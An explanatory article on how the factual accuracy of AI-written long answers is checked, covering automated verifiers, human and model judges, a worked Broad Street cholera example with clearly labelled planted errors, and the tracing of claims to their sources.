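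Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It runs several Google searches for each claim and judges the claim from the short extracts Google returns, so it can check topics that Wikipedia covers poorly. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared FActScore and SAFE with the majority vote of three people who had full internet access. FActScore agreed with the vote on 70% of claims and SAFE on 84%. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. The study's own method, BAFE, agreed with the vote on 89% of claims and used one search per claim instead of five.

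### How often current verifiers are wrong

VeriScore, another program from 2024, skips statements that can't be checked against a source, such as opinions. Like FActScore and SAFE, it gives credit for a supported claim even if the claim is irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training models to be more factual. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. One method's reward counted any supported claim as correct, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained irrelevant claims.

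These programs are also often wrong about specialist material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 621 sentences from long AI-written research reports. The table counts both contradicted and inconclusive sentences as unsupported. The last row is calculated from the published figures, which imply that about 61% of the sentences were supported.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences it accepted | Accepted sentences that were supported |
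|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 67.7% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Accepting everything | about 61% | 100% | about 61% |

All four older programs would have done better by accepting every sentence. They look for a short extract that confirms the claim, but in scientific papers the evidence is often spread over many pages. DeepFact-Eval, developed by Huang and colleagues, reads and queries whole documents. Its lead over the older programs is probably somewhat inflated, because experts had revised the test's labels after reading the arguments it generated. It costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or roughly $40 for an answer with 35 claims.

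Models that check facts also make more errors on the claims that matter most to the reader. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on claims from chatbots' answers to 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Medicine and health was the largest topic. When given the relevant page, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly labelled 77% of the supplementary claims but only 67% of those that answered the question directly. All six models did worse on the direct answers, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

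### A worked example: Broad Street, 1854

The following paragraph is a constructed example, not a real model's answer, and two of its details are deliberately false.

> In 1854 a severe outbreak of cholera struck the area around Broad Street in London. The physician John Snow suspected the street pump and obtained a list of 148 cholera deaths from the General Register Office. He found that nearly all the deaths had occurred close to the pump. A brewery near the pump employed more than 70 workmen, and none of them died of cholera. Snow presented his findings to the parish's Board of Guardians on 14 September, and the parish removed the pump handle the next day. Waste from a sick baby at 40 Broad Street had polluted the well.

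Snow described his investigation in the second edition of *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855). The table compares the paragraph with his account.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Snow's account | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A severe cholera outbreak struck the Broad Street area of London in 1854 | Over 500 fatal attacks in ten days within 250 yards of one street corner | Supported |
| Snow suspected the Broad Street pump | He suspected its water as soon as he learned where the outbreak was | Supported |
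| Snow obtained a list of cholera deaths from the General Register Office | He obtained one for the week ending 2 September | Supported |
| The list contained 148 deaths | 89 deaths | Contradicted |
| Nearly all of the deaths Snow investigated had occurred close to the pump | Only ten were in houses clearly nearer to another pump | Supported |
| A brewery near the pump employed more than 70 workmen | The owner told him so | Supported |
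| None of the brewery's workmen died of cholera | Two had been mildly ill | Supported |
| Snow met the Board of Guardians on 14 September 1854 | Thursday 7 September | Contradicted |
| The parish removed the pump handle the day after the meeting | The following day | Supported |
| Waste from a sick baby at 40 Broad Street had polluted the well | Snow could not tell where the impurities came from | Not found |

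The two planted errors are the number of deaths and the date of the meeting. Most readers wouldn't find either one odd, since both fit the story.

Snow's book doesn't mention the baby because he finished it before Henry Whitehead, a local curate, found her death in the register in 1855. Whitehead learned that her mother had emptied the washing water into a cesspool at the front of the house, and an excavation then showed that the cesspool was leaking towards the well. His findings appeared in the parish inquiry committee's report that July. A checker who used only Snow's book and treated "not found" as "false" would have rejected a claim with good contemporary evidence.

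The score depends on which claims are counted and which sources are used. Snow's book supports 7 of the 10 claims, or 70%. Leaving out the claim about the baby raises the score to 7 out of 9, or 78%. Keeping all 10 claims and adding the committee's report as a source raises it to 8 out of 10, or 80%.

How the text is split into claims also affects the error count. "The next day" could be rewritten as "the day after the meeting", which is true, or as "15 September 1854", which is false because the parish removed the pump handle on 8 September. With the second version, one wrong date would count as two errors.

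### Why "not found" doesn't mean "false"

FActScore counts a claim as an error if Wikipedia doesn't support it. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of the claims by PerplexityAI that their checkers had rejected. In seven cases, the checkers had inferred an error mainly because Wikipedia left something out, for example when an actor's page didn't mention a particular film. Another three labels were mistakes. One rejected claim was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on its page about the newspaper, but not on its page about Arbore.

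A bigger collection of sources reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Niwa and colleagues found potentially relevant pages from approved websites for all but two of their 1,913 claims. Three professional checkers read these pages, but 29% of the claims still received the label "not enough information", compared with 13% that the evidence refuted. When only one checker found evidence, the researchers kept that checker's verdict, which is sensible because the others may have overlooked the relevant passage.

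Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured what happens when a test treats claims its reference doesn't support as false. They had three models answer 300 questions with short reference answers, and a human annotator checked each of the 900 answers for false claims. Seven AI judges then labelled the same answers. Instructions to flag whatever the reference didn't support led mainly to false alarms. Instructions to flag only false claims brought the labels closer to the human annotator's in most combinations of judge and answering model. Many hallucination tests use rules closer to the first instruction, so they penalize models for adding correct details that the reference lacks.

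### When most claims are true

Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 5 of them invented, and a checker flags 90% of the invented claims and 5% of the true ones. On average it flags 4.5 invented claims and 4.75 true ones, so only about 49% of its flags are right. Of the 90.75 claims it doesn't flag, 0.5 are invented, or about 0.6%.

The balance changes with the share of invented claims, even though the checker stays the same.

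| Invented claims per 100 | Invented claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 82% | 2.6% |

A checker like this is useful for deciding what to look up. The user would examine about 9 flagged claims instead of all 100, and could expect to find almost all of the errors among those 9. Deleting every flagged claim would be a mistake, because about half of them are true.

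Existing programs can be much less efficient. In the research reports, SAFE flagged about 80% of the unsupported sentences but also 59% of the supported ones. At those rates, it would flag about 60 of the 100 claims in the example, and only about 7% of those flags would be correct.

### How well people spot invented details

People can fail to spot an altered detail even with some evidence in front of them. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o change a single detail in each of a set of medical answers. In one, it changed "with" to "without", so that the answer reported higher mortality in patients without head injuries. Three annotators saw 120 pairs of answers, each pair with a short extract from the medical literature, and had to pick the altered answer. Their majority vote was correct 53.3% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

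The paper calls the annotators "expert clinicians" in its summary but elsewhere describes them only as having biomedical training, so the result may not apply to practising doctors. The test was also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only changes that had led a model to prefer the altered answer, and the extract often lacked the sentence needed to check the answer.

Specialists also struggle to check claims in their own fields. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports on questions the researchers had proposed themselves. The organizers knew the correct labels for 143 of the sentences, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, whereas rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%. They must have misjudged at least 33 of the planted errors.

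The specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI checker's verdict and evidence. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after three rounds with increasingly capable checkers. In the first round, they rarely deferred to a mistaken checker. They kept a correct judgment against its advice on 13.3% of the sentences and gave up a correct one on 2.8%. When the specialist and the checker had both been wrong, the review corrected nothing. The specialists also saw the same sentences several times, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

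Knowing the subject well makes errors easier to notice. Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written on poetry workshops and environmental change. The summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%, although the study had nothing to do with memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), he writes that if the paper had been someone else's, he would have had no way to tell that the finding was invented. *DeepStress* (2026), which had people assess documents with planted errors, also reports that some errors were easy to recognize with prior knowledge but plausible to non-specialists.

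Part of the apparent human error comes from faulty reference answers. The *MedFabric* annotators disagreed on 73 of the 120 pairs. The researchers compared these with the full source documents and concluded that about 14% of the 120 supposed errors were only additions that the source didn't support. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), five researchers reviewed suspicious cases from fact-checking tests and classed 159 as ambiguous, compared with 68 in which the model was clearly wrong.

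Huang and colleagues re-examined the cases where their program disagreed with the labels in an older test, Factcheck-Bench, and raised the program's estimated accuracy from 82% to 93%. The new figure may be too high, because they did not review cases where the program and the label agreed, and any in which both were wrong still count as correct.

### Models as judges

Researchers often score judges with F1, the measure that SimpleQA Verified uses for answers. For a judge, it combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of errors that the judge flags:

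F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The checker in the example with 5 invented claims has a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.90, for an F1 of 0.63. If half of the claims were invented, its precision would rise to 0.95 and its F1 to 0.92. A checker with a high F1 on a test with many invented claims may therefore still give unreliable warnings in ordinary text.

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 10,000 medical questions with true and hallucinated answers. Without the source text, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.737 overall and 0.625 on the hardest cases. If half of the answers were hallucinated, as the design suggests, flagging every answer would have scored 0.667. With the source text, GPT-4o's overall F1 rose to 0.877. When it could reply "not sure", its F1 rose by about 6 points on the questions it judged, but it judged only 34% of all the questions.

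Only 0.5% of the hallucinated answers in *MedHallu* involve invented evidence, the kind of error that matters here. In 76%, the error is a misreading of the question. People wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones, so a judge could tell some of them apart by style. Kwok and colleagues removed this clue by having a model write both versions. The best model they tested scored about 60% without a source text.

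Results seem much better in a biography test that gave its judges a list of false statements to look for. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, asked dozens of models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) then had five models look for the statements on his list, which covered all the biographies. The models only had to recognize these statements and could not have found a new invention this way. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a precision of 0.987, a recall of 0.875 and an F1 of 0.93. Its own biography of him contained four errors, including the wrong year for his PhD.

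Judges tend to do better on another model's answers than on their own. *PROVE* (2026) found this for all four models it tested on questions about medical images. The surrounding text can also mislead them. When Niwa and colleagues showed judges the original question and full answer along with each claim and its evidence, the share of claims that one small open model accepted rose from 54% to 93%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

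The quality of the evidence matters even more. In the *MedFabric* tests, scores reached 91% with the right passage but fell to about 35% with an unrelated one, because the judge model treated any passage it received as reliable. A method that used evidence caught 76.5% of changed numbers and doses, but only 58.8% of changes such as "with" to "without". Wrong doses are among the errors that HealthBench's rubrics most often miss, but they are relatively easy to catch with the right document.

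### Tracing a claim to its source

A claim can match a source and still be wrong, so historians also ask who wrote the source, when, and how the writer could have known. Snow attended the meeting with the Board of Guardians and wrote about it within months, so he is a strong source for the meeting's date. But he was also trying to persuade readers that cholera spread through water, which is a reason to look for other evidence about what convinced the Board.

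Historians also look for independent corroboration. A hundred web pages that date the meeting to 7 September may all depend on Snow's book, in which case they add no further evidence. Whitehead's inquiry is better corroboration of the link between the pump and the disease, because he questioned residents himself and doubted Snow's theory when he began.

Tracing a claim to its first appearance can show that later writers have exaggerated it. Popular accounts often credit removing the Broad Street pump handle with ending London's 1854 cholera outbreak. John Snow wrote that the number of attacks had already fallen sharply by then, partly because so many people had fled, and that he couldn't tell whether the water was still infectious. A program that searched the web would probably label the popular version "supported" because many pages repeat it.

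Medical records have a similar problem. A doctor may correct a mistaken diagnosis in a later note, but the earlier note stays in the file. *VeriFact* can retrieve the old note and treat the mistake as a fact about the patient.

Illingworth recommends asking a chatbot for the original source of every factual statement and the exact sentence that supports it. The user then has to open the source, because the chatbot can invent both the reference and the quotation. He estimates that checking a figure takes about two minutes. At that rate, checking a biography with 35 claims would take about 70 minutes.

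### When a model wrote the source

Suppose a chatbot writes a web page that wrongly dates Snow's meeting to 14 September, and another chatbot later gives a user the same date. A checker that finds the page will label the claim "supported", although it has only compared one model's invention with another's. If other sites copy the page, further searching will make the date look better established.

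Outside sources can also contain false information, and Google Scholar's entries for nonexistent papers are an early example. Filtering out irrelevant evidence would not help much, because a false page about Broad Street would look highly relevant. Kwok and colleagues raised a judge's score from 61% to 74% by having it decline when the question and the passage shared few words, but their misleading passages had almost no overlap with the question.

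An approved list of sources offers some protection. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence from 1,397 website domains, including those of government bodies, universities and newspapers, and excluded blogs. But they approved whole domains rather than individual pages, so a model-written article on a newspaper's site could still count as evidence.

For historical facts, a checker can often use a scan of the original document or a book printed before chatbots existed. A drug approved in 2026 has no literature that old, so the checker has to look up its dose in the regulator's approved label or the published trials. The checker needs to read the label or trial report itself, because a model may have written any summary of it.
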